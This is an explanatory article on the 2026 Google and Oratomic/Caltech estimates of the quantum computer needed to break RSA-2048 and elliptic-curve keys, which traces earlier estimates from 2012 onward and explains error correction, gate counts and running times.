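# Google's and Oratomic's 2026 estimates of the quantum computer needed to break public-key encryption

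## What the two papers are and what a resource estimate counts

At the end of March 2026, two research groups published separate estimates of the quantum computer needed to break widely used public-key encryption. A quantum computer calculates with qubits, units of information that obey the laws of quantum mechanics, and it would solve a few mathematical problems vastly faster than an ordinary computer. The security of most online communication depends on two of those problems being hard to solve. The quantum computers of 2026 are too small and too error-prone to break this encryption. Specialists call a machine that could break it a cryptographically relevant quantum computer. A resource estimate is a calculation of how many qubits and how much time such a machine would need.

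A team from the start-up Oratomic and the California Institute of Technology posted the first paper, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, on 30 March, though it is dated 31 March. According to Caltech, Madelyn Cain and Qian Xu are joint first authors, and the senior authors include the physicist John Preskill and Oratomic's chief executive, Dolev Bluvstein. The team designed a computer whose qubits are single neutral atoms held in laser beams, and concluded that about 10,000 atoms could be enough. Google Quantum AI announced the second paper, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, on 31 March and revised it in April. Ryan Babbush, its first author, and his colleagues estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits, which are small circuits on a chip, could break one common kind of key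 in minutes.

Google and Oratomic published separate papers, though a reader of the April news could easily have thought there was one joint paper. Ostrovsky (2026), in *AI Helped Spark a Quantum Breakthrough. The World 'Is Not Prepared'*, opened TIME's report with "new papers" from both companies, then relayed criticism of "the paper" without saying which one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, described two announcements, one from Caltech about reducing the resources needed for error correction and one from Google about reducing those needed to run the code-breaking algorithm.

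Oratomic's paper relies partly on Google's, but not the other way round. To estimate the resources needed to break an elliptic-curve key, Cain and colleagues needed a circuit, meaning the full sequence of operations that the quantum computer would perform. They used the two circuits from the Google paper, which they cite even though their own paper went online first. For RSA, the other main kind of key, they used older circuits, chiefly the one in Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025), also from Google. An error in Google's new circuits would therefore affect Oratomic's elliptic-curve figures but not its RSA figures.

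In PQShield's *Improved Quantum Attacks on Elliptic Curves* (2026), the cryptographers Thomas Prest and Thom Wiggers divide the work needed for an attack into four steps: making good physical qubits, combining them into reliable logical ones, finding an efficient algorithm, and exploiting the result. They place Oratomic's contribution at the second step and Google's at the third and fourth, which fairly describes what was new. Babbush and colleagues also estimated how many physical qubits their circuits would need, but they used an error-correction layout similar to Gidney's.

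### The keys at risk

Public-key cryptography gives each user a public key that anyone may see and a private key that stays secret. Whoever holds the private key can read messages meant for its owner or sign documents and payments in the owner's name. The two keys are mathematically related, so anyone could in principle calculate the private key from the public one, and security depends on how long that calculation would take.

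RSA, named after its inventors Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, relies on the fact that two large prime numbers are easy to multiply but hard to recover by factoring their product. In RSA-2048, the product is 2,048 binary digits long. Elliptic-curve cryptography (ECC) uses points on a curve and a rule for adding them. The private key is a whole number *k*, and the public key is the point *Q* = *kG*, the sum of *k* copies of a fixed point *G*. Finding *k* from *Q* and *G* is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem.

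ECC-256 means elliptic-curve cryptography with 256-bit keys, which can use any of several curves. *Quantum resource estimates for computing elliptic curve discrete logarithms* (2017) lists widely used curves, including P-256, a US government standard, and secp256k1, which Bitcoin and Ethereum use. Google's circuits are for secp256k1, while Cain and colleagues state their headline running time for P-256. Andersen and Greplova (2026) note in *Expert commentary* that, outside cryptocurrency, RSA is common in server certificates and digital signatures, but ECC is now more common than RSA on the internet.

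In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that solves both problems efficiently. An attacker with a large enough quantum computer could therefore calculate a private key from the public key alone. "Efficiently" refers to how the work grows with the length of the key. *Resource Estimation via Efficient Compilation of Key Quantum Primitives* (2026) gives a textbook count of 2*N* qubits and 4*N*³ operations to factor an *N*-bit number. Doubling the length of an RSA key would thus double the qubits and multiply the operations by eight, which would hinder an attacker but is unlikely to stop one. The lasting remedy is post-quantum cryptography, which provides encryption and signatures that run on ordinary computers and rest on other problems, chosen to resist both quantum and ordinary attacks.

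Elliptic-curve (ECC) keys are easier than RSA keys for a quantum computer to break because they are shorter. *Quantum-Resistant Cryptography* (2021) explains that the best known classical attacks on ECC take exponential time, while those on RSA take sub-exponential time, though they are still impractical at full key length. Designers could therefore give ECC much shorter keys for the same security against ordinary computers. Shor's algorithm solves both problems efficiently, so the shorter key takes less quantum computation to break.

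The usual target is 128-bit security, at which the best known classical attack would take about 2¹²⁸ steps. According to the survey *Quantum algorithms* (2023), ECC reaches this target with 256-bit keys, while RSA needs 3,072-bit keys. The survey cites an early estimate that attacking ECC takes about a third as many logical qubits as attacking RSA, and a hundredth as many of the costliest operations. RSA-2048 falls short of the target, and a table in *Shor's discrete logarithm quantum algorithm for elliptic curves* (2003) pairs it with a 224-bit curve. ECC-256 is therefore somewhat stronger than RSA-2048 against an ordinary computer but considerably weaker against a quantum one. The same table gives roughly 1,500 qubits for breaking ECC-256 and 4,096 for RSA-2048. The attack on ECC is also a shorter computation, which leaves fewer opportunities for errors, and *Assessing the Benefits and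 Risks of Quantum Computers* (2024) concludes that it could succeed on a noisier machine.

### Physical and logical qubits

The qubits in that 2003 table are ideal and never fail. Real hardware uses physical qubits, such as atoms or superconducting circuits, which make errors. The physical error rate is the chance that one basic operation fails, and both papers assume a rate of about one in a thousand. At that rate, a computation with many millions of steps would fail almost at once.

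Error correction deals with this by spreading the information in one qubit across many physical qubits, which together form a protected unit called a logical qubit. The machine repeatedly checks whether groups of physical qubits are still consistent with one another, without reading the stored information. A program on an ordinary computer, called the decoder, uses the results to infer which errors have probably occurred. Each round of checking takes one cycle time.

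Each physical qubit added to a logical qubit is another part that can fail, so adding qubits makes the logical qubit more reliable only if the physical error rate is below a limit called the error threshold. Above that limit, adding qubits makes the logical qubit less reliable.

The best understood scheme is the surface code, which arranges physical qubits in a rectangular grid and needs links only between neighbours. This suits chips, where qubits cannot move, but it takes many physical qubits to make each logical one. In Gidney's layout, an active logical qubit occupies 2(*d* + 1)² physical qubits. Here *d* is the code distance, the smallest number of errors that can corrupt the stored information without detection. To reduce the chance of failure to 10⁻¹⁵ per round of checking, he needed a distance of 25, which takes 1,352 physical qubits per active logical qubit.

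High-rate codes pack many logical qubits into one shared block. A code's "rate" is its ratio of logical to physical qubits. Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* puts the surface code at one logical qubit for every few hundred to few thousand physical ones. It gives about one in ten as typical of the high-rate family that the Oratomic team uses, with recent codes reaching one in two. This family is called quantum low-density parity-check (qLDPC) codes. "Low-density" means that each check involves only a few qubits. Those qubits may be far apart, so the hardware needs long-range links. Atoms suit these codes because laser beams can carry one atom across the array to meet another. Caltech puts Oratomic's scheme at about five physical qubits per logical qubit.

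### The expensive gates

A gate is a basic operation on qubits. The Toffoli gate acts on three qubits, flipping one if the other two are both 1, and the arithmetic in Shor's algorithm uses an enormous number of these gates. Error-correcting codes make some gates easy to perform on logical qubits, but not the Toffoli gate in these designs. To perform a Toffoli gate, the machine has to prepare an auxiliary state called a magic state, filter it until it is almost free of error, and then use it up in the process. Part of the hardware, the magic-state factories, only produces these states. That is why Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, single out Toffoli gates as the main driver of running time for many algorithms.

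Some papers instead count T gates, a simpler kind of gate that also consumes magic states. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026) counts one Toffoli gate as about four T gates for algorithms of this type, so the gate count for the same computation can be four times higher in one paper than in another.

The two kinds of key now differ mainly in how many gates it takes to break them. Gidney's 2025 circuit for RSA-2048 needs about 1,400 logical qubits, roughly as many as Google's circuits for ECC-256. But it needs 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, while Google's need 70 to 90 million.

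### From algorithm to machine

A resource estimate is a calculation of how large an assumed type of quantum computer must be, and how long it must run, to carry out a chosen algorithm. The algorithm determines the number of logical qubits and gates. The error-correcting code determines how many physical qubits are needed to encode the logical ones and how many rounds of error checking each gate takes. The hardware's cycle time determines how long those rounds take.

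As an invented example, suppose an algorithm needs 100 logical qubits and 1 million Toffoli gates, and the code uses 500 physical qubits for each logical one. Holding the data then takes 50,000 physical qubits. Suppose also that one magic-state factory occupies 10,000 physical qubits and produces one state, enough for one Toffoli gate, every 100 cycles. With one factory, the machine has 60,000 physical qubits and runs for 100 million cycles. With ten factories, it has 150,000 physical qubits and, if the algorithm can use the states as fast as they arrive, runs for 10 million cycles.

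| Invented machine | Physical qubits | Time at 1 microsecond per cycle | Time at 1 millisecond per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factory | 60,000 | 100 seconds | about 28 hours |
| Ten factories | 150,000 | 10 seconds | about 3 hours |

The two cycle times are realistic, although the machine is hypothetical. Andersen and Greplova give 1 microsecond as typical for qubits on chips and 1 millisecond for atoms, a thousandfold difference. Google's researchers call machines built from the faster hardware (superconducting, photonic and silicon) fast-clock machines, and those built from the slower hardware (neutral atoms and trapped ions) slow-clock machines. On a fast-clock machine, the reaction time also starts to matter. This is the time the control system needs to interpret a measurement and decide what to do next. Gidney assumes a reaction time of 10 microseconds, or ten of his cycles.

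His estimate for RSA-2048 gives figures for the same layers. He keeps 1,280 idle logical qubits in dense storage at 430 physical qubits each, and 131 active ones at 1,352 each. Another 170,352 physical qubits are for the region that holds the factories and does the computing. The total is 897,864, which he rounds up to a million for safety. One run takes about 12 hours and the method needs about nine runs, so the whole job takes roughly five days, which he rounds up to a week.

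The layers also affect one another. A longer run gives every logical qubit more time to fail, so it needs a stronger code. Gidney counts about 7 × 10¹³ opportunities for failure in one 12-hour run. At his chosen failure rate of 10⁻¹⁵ each, the run has a 93% chance of finishing without a failure. A run a hundred times longer on the same code would almost certainly fail.

### Trading qubits for time

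In the invented example, the extra factories make the computation ten times faster but require two and a half times as many qubits. A designer who accepts a longer runtime can therefore remove factories and build a smaller machine. *Assessing requirements to scale to practical quantum advantage* (2022) compares two such versions of a physics simulation, one with enough factories to run at full speed and a slower one with fewer. Removing factories can save only so many qubits, because the computation needs its data qubits at any speed.

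The choice of algorithm also involves a tradeoff between the number of qubits and the number of gates. Of Google's two circuits for ECC-256, one uses fewer than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other uses fewer than 1,450 and 70 million. Gidney's two estimates for RSA-2048 differ much more. In 2019 he and Martin Ekerå estimated 20 million physical qubits and eight hours; in 2025, with the same assumptions about hardware, he estimated under a million qubits and about five days. Much of the reduction in qubits came from better methods rather than from accepting a longer running time. He attributes the longer running time mainly to extra Toffoli gates and fewer factories.

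The count also depends on the assumed hardware. Jeff Thompson, a Princeton physicist who runs a rival atomic-qubit company, told Ostrovsky that shrinking the machine is very easy "if you just assume better qubits". *The Fast for the Curious* (2025), which tabulates estimates for many problems, warns that the estimates can't be compared because their assumptions differ.

A qubit count therefore means little without the running time and the assumptions behind it. Oratomic estimates that a machine with about 10,000 atomic qubits would take almost three years to break a single ECC-256 key. A version with 26,000 would take about ten days, but it relies on more speculative ways of running gates in parallel.

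## Earlier estimates, from 2012 to February 2026

Published estimates of the machine needed to break RSA-2048 fell from about a billion physical qubits in 2012 to about 100,000 in February 2026. For most of that time, the leading estimates assumed similar hardware, with qubits in a flat grid, links between neighbours and about one error per thousand operations. Better arithmetic, smaller magic-state factories and denser storage brought the figure to just under a million in 2025. The next tenfold reduction also required links between qubits that are not neighbours. Elliptic-curve keys received much less attention, and in 2019 the published gate counts still made ECC-256 look harder to break than RSA-2048.

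### From a billion qubits to 20 million

Fowler, Mariantoni and colleagues (2012), in *A primer on surface codes*, estimated the resources needed to factor a 2,000-bit number, slightly shorter than an RSA-2048 key. They chose a circuit that uses relatively few logical qubits, about 4,000, and performs about 300 billion Toffoli gates in sequence. They assumed each gate takes about three measurement cycles and each cycle takes 100 nanoseconds, so the computation would take 26.7 hours.

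Only about a tenth of this machine held data, and the rest consisted of factories that made magic states. Each Toffoli gate used seven of these states, so the factories had to produce about 2.2 trillion in little more than a day. One factory covered about 70,000 physical qubits and took about 100 microseconds per state, so thousands had to run in parallel.

These figures come from the August 2012 version, which gives a total of 220 million physical qubits. A revision that October raised the total to about a billion, with a running time still of about a day. Most later comparisons use the billion, but both numbers are cited. In the August version, reducing the qubits' error rate tenfold cut the total to about 20 million without changing the running time.

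Seven years later, Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, lowered the estimate to 20 million qubits without assuming better qubits. They also tabulated the estimates published in between. O'Gorman and Campbell (2017) had estimated 230 million qubits and 3.7 days, and Gheorghiu and Mosca (2019) 170 million qubits and one day. O'Gorman and Campbell assumed that any qubit could interact with any other and that each cycle took 10 microseconds, while Gheorghiu and Mosca assumed that only neighbouring qubits could interact and that each cycle took 0.2 microseconds.

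To compare machines of different sizes and speeds, Gidney and Ekerå multiplied the number of qubits by the running time. The product is 1,100 million qubit-days for Fowler's machine, taken at a billion qubits; 850 million and 170 million for the two later papers; and 5.9 million for their own. They warned readers to check the hardware assumptions before comparing these products, since a cycle time five times shorter cuts the product to a fifth without any improvement in method. They allowed the control system 10 microseconds to react to a measurement, while Fowler and colleagues had allowed 0.1 microseconds, so their lower figure doesn't come from assuming faster hardware.

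Most of the gates in Shor's algorithm are used for modular exponentiation, which raises a fixed number to a very large power and keeps only the remainder after dividing by the number to be factored. The job needs a quantum computer because it does this for an enormous range of powers at once. For an *n*-bit number, the textbook method breaks the exponentiation into 2*n* multiplications. Each multiplication takes 2*n* modular additions, which also keep only the remainder. Each modular addition takes five plain additions, and each plain addition takes 2*n* Toffoli gates. The total is 40*n*³ Toffoli gates, the count that Fowler and colleagues used.

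Gidney and Ekerå reduced this to about 0.3*n*³, or 2.7 billion Toffoli gates for RSA-2048, by combining several methods. In windowed arithmetic, an ordinary computer calculates a table of possible results in advance, and the quantum computer replaces a group of small operations with a single lookup. Ekerå and Johan Håstad had earlier found a variant of Shor's algorithm that shortens the exponent from 2*n* bits to about 1.5*n*, so the machine does fewer multiplications. Christof Zalka's way of storing numbers allows modular additions to be replaced with plain ones, which take fewer gates. Gidney and Ekerå also split long additions into pieces that run in parallel. This introduces small errors, but they calculated a limit on them.

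The machine needed fewer factories because it had fewer gates to supply. Gidney and Ekerå used 28, each producing the state for a whole Toffoli gate, and estimated that Fowler's machine would need 1,200 factories for the simpler T gates. They also estimated that a version with a single factory would take six days instead of about eight hours but still need 16 million qubits. By 2019, most of the machine was used to hold and connect the data, so a much smaller one would have to hold less data or pack it more tightly.

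Gidney and Ekerå described their figures as "ballpark", with "large systemic uncertainties". Doubling the physical error rate, for example, would add more than 10% to the number of qubits.

### Under a million qubits

In May 2025 Gidney estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take under a million qubits and under a week, with the same hardware assumptions as the 2019 estimate. The biggest change was that the number of logical qubits fell from somewhat more than 3*n* (over 6,000) to about 1,400.

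Before 2024 no one knew how to factor an *n*-bit number with fewer than 1.5*n* logical qubits. Many researchers assumed that *n* was the minimum, because arithmetic on *n*-bit numbers seemed to need a register of *n* qubits. Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher avoided the *n*-qubit register in 2024 by using residue arithmetic, which replaces one large number with its remainders after division by many small primes.

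For example, dividing 52 by 3, 5 and 7 leaves remainders of 1, 2 and 3, and no other whole number from 0 to 104 leaves the same remainders. A computer can add or multiply two numbers by working on each remainder separately and reconstructing the answer at the end, so it never has to store a long number while calculating. For RSA-2048, the method needs more than 20,000 primes, each about 21 or 22 bits long. The quantum computer processes the primes one at a time in the same small register and adds each contribution to a running total.

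That total would normally be 2,048 bits long, but an approximation is enough. Shor's algorithm finds a repeating pattern, which survives if the machine keeps only the leading bits of the total (33 in Gidney's version). The rounding errors stay small because the last stage of the calculation consists of additions, whereas each step in a chain of multiplications would magnify the earlier errors.

Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher's method used fewer qubits but took longer. By Gidney's account, it needed 2 trillion Toffoli gates, compared with 3 billion for the 2019 design, so it used roughly a thousand times as many gates to reduce the number of logical qubits by a factor of six. Gidney cut the gate count by more than a hundredfold, to 6.5 billion. Part of the saving came from windowed arithmetic, which the 2019 design also used. This technique looks up the combined effect of several steps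 at once, which shortens the calculation for each prime and reduces the number of primes needed. Gidney also merged the step that clears one prime's working data with the step that prepares the next.

Two advances in error correction made the machine even smaller. One was the dense storage for idle logical qubits, a form of the surface code that Gidney and three colleagues had introduced in 2023. The other was magic state cultivation, which grows a good magic state within a small patch of qubits and discards it if a check fails. Earlier factories made many poor states and distilled them in two stages, and cultivation replaces the first. Each factory now covered 3 by 4 logical patches, compared with 15 by 8 in 2019, and Gidney needed only six factories.

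Parts of Gidney's estimate have not been fully proved or simulated. He conjectured that an ordinary computer can always find a suitable set of primes quickly. He tested this numerically and found a set for the published RSA-2048 challenge number in ten seconds on a 128-core machine. The dense storage is a larger uncertainty. Gidney was "a bit worried" that it would perform slightly worse while the computation was reading from it, so he rounded his total up to a million qubits and left detailed simulation for later.

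Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* presents the estimates of a billion, 20 million and under a million qubits as one series, and credits the last drop to better algorithms and better error correction. It says the first two estimates rest on the same physical assumptions. That is roughly true, although the 2019 paper allowed for a slower control system and a slightly longer key. Neither difference favours the later estimate, so easier assumptions do not explain the fall from a billion to 20 million.

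Gidney wrote that he saw no way to reduce the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing the physical assumptions about the hardware.

### Different hardware

One round of error checking takes about a millisecond on neutral atoms, compared with a microsecond on superconducting chips, so surface-code methods that take hours or days on those chips would take years on atoms. In *Resource Analysis of Low-Overhead Transversal Architectures for Reconfigurable Atom Arrays*, Zhou, Duckering and colleagues (2025) reduced the estimated time to break RSA-2048 to 5.6 days, with 19 million atoms and a 1-millisecond cycle. Most of the group worked at Harvard or at QuEra, an atomic-qubit company, and it included Bluvstein and Cain, who later worked on the Oratomic paper.

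The saving came from changing how two logical qubits interact. On a chip, the usual method joins two surface-code patches along an edge. A single round of checks during the join may contain errors, so the machine repeats the checks about *d* times, where *d* is the code distance. For a computation of this size, *d* is around 30, so one logical operation takes around 30 rounds. Atoms can be moved, which allows a transversal gate. Laser beams carry one patch into the other until every atom sits beside its counterpart, and all the pairs then interact at once. Errors don't spread between atoms within a patch, so about one round of checks per operation is enough.

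In return, decoding is harder, because an error in one logical qubit can pass to its partner during the gate, so the decoder must consider several logical qubits together. Zhou and colleagues laid out the machine so that most interactions stayed local, which limited the decoding work and the time spent moving atoms. They also used the windowed arithmetic and split additions from the 2019 design. Their estimated run time was nearly 50 times shorter than existing estimates on similar assumptions, with no more qubits.

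Their error rates come from approximate formulas, which they checked in some limiting cases, rather than from a simulation of the whole machine. Zhou and colleagues reduced the estimated running time but kept the number of qubits roughly the same as in 2019. They thought high-rate codes could probably reduce the number of qubits, and that later designs could combine both improvements.

In February 2026, Webster, Berent and colleagues, all at the Sydney company Iceberg Quantum, estimated in *The Pinnacle Architecture* that about 98,000 physical qubits could break RSA-2048 in a month. Their design, Pinnacle, uses high-rate codes to reduce the number of qubits needed. They kept Gidney's error rate of one in a thousand, 1-microsecond cycle and 10-microsecond reaction time, but dropped his requirement that qubits connect only to their neighbours. In Pinnacle, a qubit must also connect to more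 distant qubits in its block. The blocks have a fixed size, so these links do not get longer as the machine grows.

Longer links allow one block to hold 16 logical qubits. A block that only stores data takes 1,020 physical qubits, or about 64 per logical qubit, compared with 430 in Gidney's dense storage. A block that can also compute takes 1,620, or about 100 per logical qubit, compared with 1,352 in his active patches. Pinnacle also makes its magic states in a high-rate block, which prepares one state while it delivers another.

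Webster and colleagues kept the core of Gidney's algorithm but let the machine work on several primes at once. Each prime needs its own working register, but all the registers can read the same input data, which takes up about ten times as much space as one working register. Working on a second prime at the same time therefore takes far fewer qubits than building a second machine. The expected time falls from a month to a week with 151,000 qubits, and to a day with 471,000. With a million qubits it is about ten hours, compared with Gidney's five days. All these times include the repeated runs the method needs.

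Allowing a year instead of a month saves only about a thousand of the 98,000 qubits, because by then the machine has a single worker and it needs almost all the remaining qubits to hold the data and perform one gate at a time.

The weak point in these figures is the evidence for the error rates. The design for RSA-2048 uses codes of distance 24, but Webster and colleagues simulated logical operations on codes of distance 4, 6 and 10 and extrapolated the fitted curve to the larger code. They also used a decoder that finds the most likely set of errors but isn't designed to keep up with a running machine, and they left a fast enough decoder for later work. The estimate therefore depends on the trend continuing and on someone building a decoder that is much faster and nearly as accurate.

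Gidney had written nine months earlier that he could not plausibly claim a hundred thousand qubits would be enough. His physical assumptions included links only between neighbouring qubits, so Pinnacle does not contradict him. Webster and colleagues thought that codes with still higher rates could plausibly bring another tenfold reduction. Cain and colleagues claimed such a reduction the following month, for a machine whose qubits are atoms that can move across the whole array.

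### Elliptic-curve keys

RSA-2048 had become the standard test for designs of large quantum computers. It is convenient because 2,048 bits is the default key length in several widely used programs, and because groups that use it can compare their results directly with earlier ones. When Gidney and Ekerå compiled gate counts from earlier papers in 2019, they listed seven constructions for factoring but only one for elliptic curves.

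Attacking an elliptic-curve key also involves more awkward arithmetic than factoring. To factor a number, the quantum computer multiplies repeatedly by constants that an ordinary computer has worked out beforehand, but to attack an elliptic-curve key, it has to add points on the curve. Adding two points means finding the slope of the line through them, (*y*₂ − *y*₁)/(*x*₂ − *x*₁), which requires a modular division. Division takes far more gates than addition or multiplication, and some of the shortcuts for factoring do not obviously carry over. Gidney and Ekerå expected windowed arithmetic to help substantially with elliptic curves, but the divisions made them unsure whether Zalka's way of storing numbers would work.

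The only elliptic-curve construction in their list came from *Quantum resource estimates for computing elliptic curve discrete logarithms* (2017), by Martin Roetteler and three colleagues. Its circuit needs a little over 9*n* logical qubits for an *n*-bit curve. For ECC-256, that is about 2,300 logical qubits, and the circuit uses about 130 billion Toffoli gates. The paper does not estimate the number of physical qubits.

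This estimate made the elliptic-curve key look almost fifty times as much work to break as RSA-2048, for which Gidney and Ekerå needed 2.7 billion gates. The gap reflected how much more effort researchers had put into factoring. Fowler's older factoring method, which lacked the newer shortcuts, would need about 1.2 trillion Toffoli gates for RSA-3072, the RSA key that matches ECC-256 in strength against ordinary computers. The elliptic-curve method also lacked those shortcuts, and it needed about a ninth as many gates.

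Thomas Häner and colleagues made the expected improvement in *Improved quantum circuits for elliptic curve discrete logarithms* (2020). They applied windowed arithmetic to point addition and redesigned the division. Some versions of their circuit used fewer qubits, and others used fewer gates or ran faster. The smallest version for a 256-bit key used 2,124 logical qubits.

In *Performance Analysis of a Repetition Cat Code Architecture* (2023), Élie Gouzien and colleagues estimated that 126,133 physical cat qubits could break a 256-bit key in nine hours. Ordinary qubits are subject to both bit flips, which exchange 0 and 1, and phase flips, which disturb the relation between them. A cat qubit is a superconducting device that stores information in a microwave field and makes bit flips extremely rare. The error-correcting code then has to correct only phase flips, which it can do with a row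 of qubits instead of the surface code's grid. The low total depends on cat qubits suppressing bit flips as strongly as the estimate assumes.

In the same year Daniel Litinski, of the photonic computing company PsiQuantum, reduced the number of gates much further. His paper, *How to compute a 256-bit elliptic curve private key*, gives a headline figure of 50 million Toffoli gates per key, but this applies only when an attacker breaks many keys together and shares some of the work among them. Breaking a single key alone takes about 200 million Toffoli gates, more than 600 times fewer than the 2017 estimate. He estimated that the machine would need about 9 million physical qubits. He used the surface code but assumed long-range links between the computer's modules, which photonic hardware might provide.

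Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher then applied their space-saving approach to elliptic curves in *Reducing the Number of Qubits in Quantum Discrete Logarithms on Elliptic Curves* (2026). Their method needed about 1,100 logical qubits for a 256-bit key, around half as many as that of Häner and colleagues. But the gate count rose back to more than 100 billion, close to the 2017 figure.

Before March 2026, no published circuit for ECC-256 combined Litinski's low gate count with Chevignard's low qubit count. Factoring had faced a similar tradeoff in 2024, and Gidney took about a year to eliminate most of the extra gates that came with using fewer qubits. Google's circuits achieved a comparable reduction for elliptic curves, with fewer than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates.

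### Comparing different machines

The table lists the main estimates for each kind of key. Three of the ECC-256 estimates give the number of logical qubits but not physical qubits, and they do not assume any particular hardware.

| Estimate | Target | Qubits | Time or Toffoli gates | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fowler and colleagues, 2012 | 2,000-bit number | 220 million, revised to about 1 billion | about a day | grid with neighbour links, 0.1-microsecond measurements |
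| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | grid with neighbour links, 1-microsecond cycle |
| Gidney, May 2025 | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | under a week | same as 2019 |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2025 | RSA-2048 | 19 million | 5.6 days | movable neutral atoms, 1-millisecond cycle |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | RSA-2048 | 98,000 | 1 month | longer links, 1-microsecond cycle |
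| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | RSA-2048 | 1.1 million | 1 year | longer links, 1-millisecond cycle |
| Roetteler and colleagues, 2017 | ECC-256 | about 2,300 logical | 130 billion gates | none |
| Häner and colleagues, 2020 | ECC-256 | 2,124 logical (smallest version) | varies by version | none |
| Gouzien and colleagues, 2023 | ECC-256 | 126,133 cat qubits | 9 hours | superconducting cat qubits |
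| Litinski, 2023 | ECC-256 | about 9 million | about 200 million gates for one key | photonic-style modules with long-range links |
| Chevignard and colleagues, 2026 | ECC-256 | about 1,100 logical | over 100 billion gates | none |

Sorting this table by number of qubits would be misleading. The two Pinnacle rows describe the same design, algorithm and error rate, but one assumes a 1-microsecond cycle and the other a 1-millisecond cycle. The faster machine finishes in a month with 98,000 qubits, while the slower one needs eleven times as many and still takes a year. To finish in a month, the slower machine would need 13 million qubits. With only 98,000 atoms, the same computation would take about a thousand times as long at atomic speeds as it does on the faster machine.

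The qubits themselves also differ. If the physical error rate is one in ten thousand, which Webster and colleagues consider typical of trapped ions, the smallest Pinnacle machine shrinks from about 97,000 qubits to 53,000. A cat qubit does part of the error correction itself, so 126,133 of them are not equivalent to the same number of atoms or ordinary superconducting circuits. Qubit counts also leave out the need for longer links, which may be harder to build on a chip than additional qubits. Gidney dealt with these differences by charting only past estimates with comparable physical assumptions, which excluded at least two well-known papers.

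Which design is better can depend on the hardware. On a machine with a 1-microsecond cycle, Pinnacle needs about a tenth as many qubits as Gidney's surface-code design. But Webster and colleagues calculated that with 19 million qubits and a 1-millisecond cycle, the conditions Zhou and colleagues had assumed for atoms, Pinnacle would take 21 days, compared with 5.6 days for Zhou's surface-code machine. Pinnacle is slower in this case because each of its logical operations lasts 26 cycles, while Zhou's transversal gates need only about one.

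## Google's estimate for elliptic-curve keys on superconducting qubits

In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated that a superconducting quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a key on the curve secp256k1 in about 20 minutes. If the machine does half of the work before it has the public key, it needs about nine minutes to finish once it has the key. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a quantum computer might be able to break a key while a payment is still waiting to be recorded. The journal *PRX Quantum* has since published the paper with the same headline figures.

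The Google team designed two versions of the circuit, one with fewer logical qubits and the other with fewer gates.

| Version | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Physical qubits | Full run | Wait after preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer qubits | at most 1,200 | at most 90 million | under 500,000 | 23 minutes | about 12 minutes |
| Fewer gates | at most 1,450 | at most 70 million | under 500,000 | 18 minutes | about 9 minutes |

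Adding points on the curve uses nearly all the gates. The textbook method needs 512 additions for a 256-bit key, but windowed arithmetic and other standard shortcuts reduce this to 28. Each addition uses up to 2.7 million Toffoli gates in the first version and 2.1 million in the second, plus about 200,000 for table lookups. The totals for the two versions are about 81 million and 64 million gates, somewhat below the published limits.

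The reduction comes from a method of adding two points on the curve that uses fewer computing resources. Gidney (2026) wrote in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that he had found the method about a year earlier. Google withheld the circuits but published a cryptographic proof that they exist. By June, an outside researcher had published circuits with similar resource requirements.

### The assumed machine

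The estimate assumes hardware close to what Gidney assumed for RSA-2048 in 2025. One basic operation in a thousand is assumed to fail, and the qubits lie on a flat chip, each connected only to its four nearest neighbours. The logical qubits use surface codes, with dense storage for idle ones, and the control system takes 10 microseconds to react to a measurement. Babbush and colleagues consider this a scaled-up version of processors that Google has already demonstrated. The increase in scale would be considerable, since Google's Willow chip has 105 physical qubits, according to Physics World.

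Google's machine needs about as many logical qubits as Gidney's machine for RSA-2048, but it can be smaller because its circuit has far fewer Toffoli gates. Fewer gates mean fewer opportunities for an error, so each logical qubit needs less protection. However, Babbush and colleagues give only an upper limit for the number of physical qubits, without an itemised layout like the one Gidney published. Their cryptographic proof covers only the logical qubits and gates, so outsiders have less evidence for the figure of 500,000 physical qubits than for the 1,200 or 1,450 logical qubits.

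Babbush and colleagues estimate that high-rate codes could shrink the machine further. The "bicycle" architecture could bring the total closer to 100,000 physical qubits, and a design like Pinnacle could go below that. They chose the larger machine because its chip would be simpler. The bicycle design connects each qubit to seven others, some of them far away, and no one had demonstrated this on a superconducting device. Pinnacle needs ten connections per qubit, and its wiring cannot lie flat. Its codes also lacked extensive simulations and efficient decoders.

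More connections might also raise the qubits' error rate, so a chip with complicated wiring may be harder to manufacture at an error rate of one in a thousand than a simply wired chip with several times as many qubits. Babbush and colleagues therefore judged half a million qubits on a flat chip to be the better understood option and probably the more feasible one, though they described the search for practical high-rate codes as promising. Google builds this kind of flat chip, so its researchers know the engineering well but also have a stake in the approach.

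### From gates to minutes

The running time depends on how fast the machine can perform Toffoli gates one after another. Babbush and colleagues assumed that the control system's 10-microsecond reaction time is the bottleneck. They added 50% for other delays, making 15 microseconds per gate:

- 70 million gates × 15 microseconds = 1,050 seconds, or about 18 minutes
- 90 million gates × 15 microseconds = 1,350 seconds, or about 23 minutes

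The machine can do about half of this work before it has a key to break, because the first half of Shor's algorithm for elliptic curves uses only the curve's fixed point *G*, which is the same for every user. The second half, which is about as long, uses the public key *Q*. A machine could therefore hold the result of the first half until a public key appears, then run the second half in about 9 minutes with one circuit or 12 with the other.

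Preparation shortens the wait but not the total running time, which is still 18 or 23 minutes for a single key. In their announcement, Babbush and Neven gave the running time as "a few minutes", which is closer to the nine-minute wait than to the full run.

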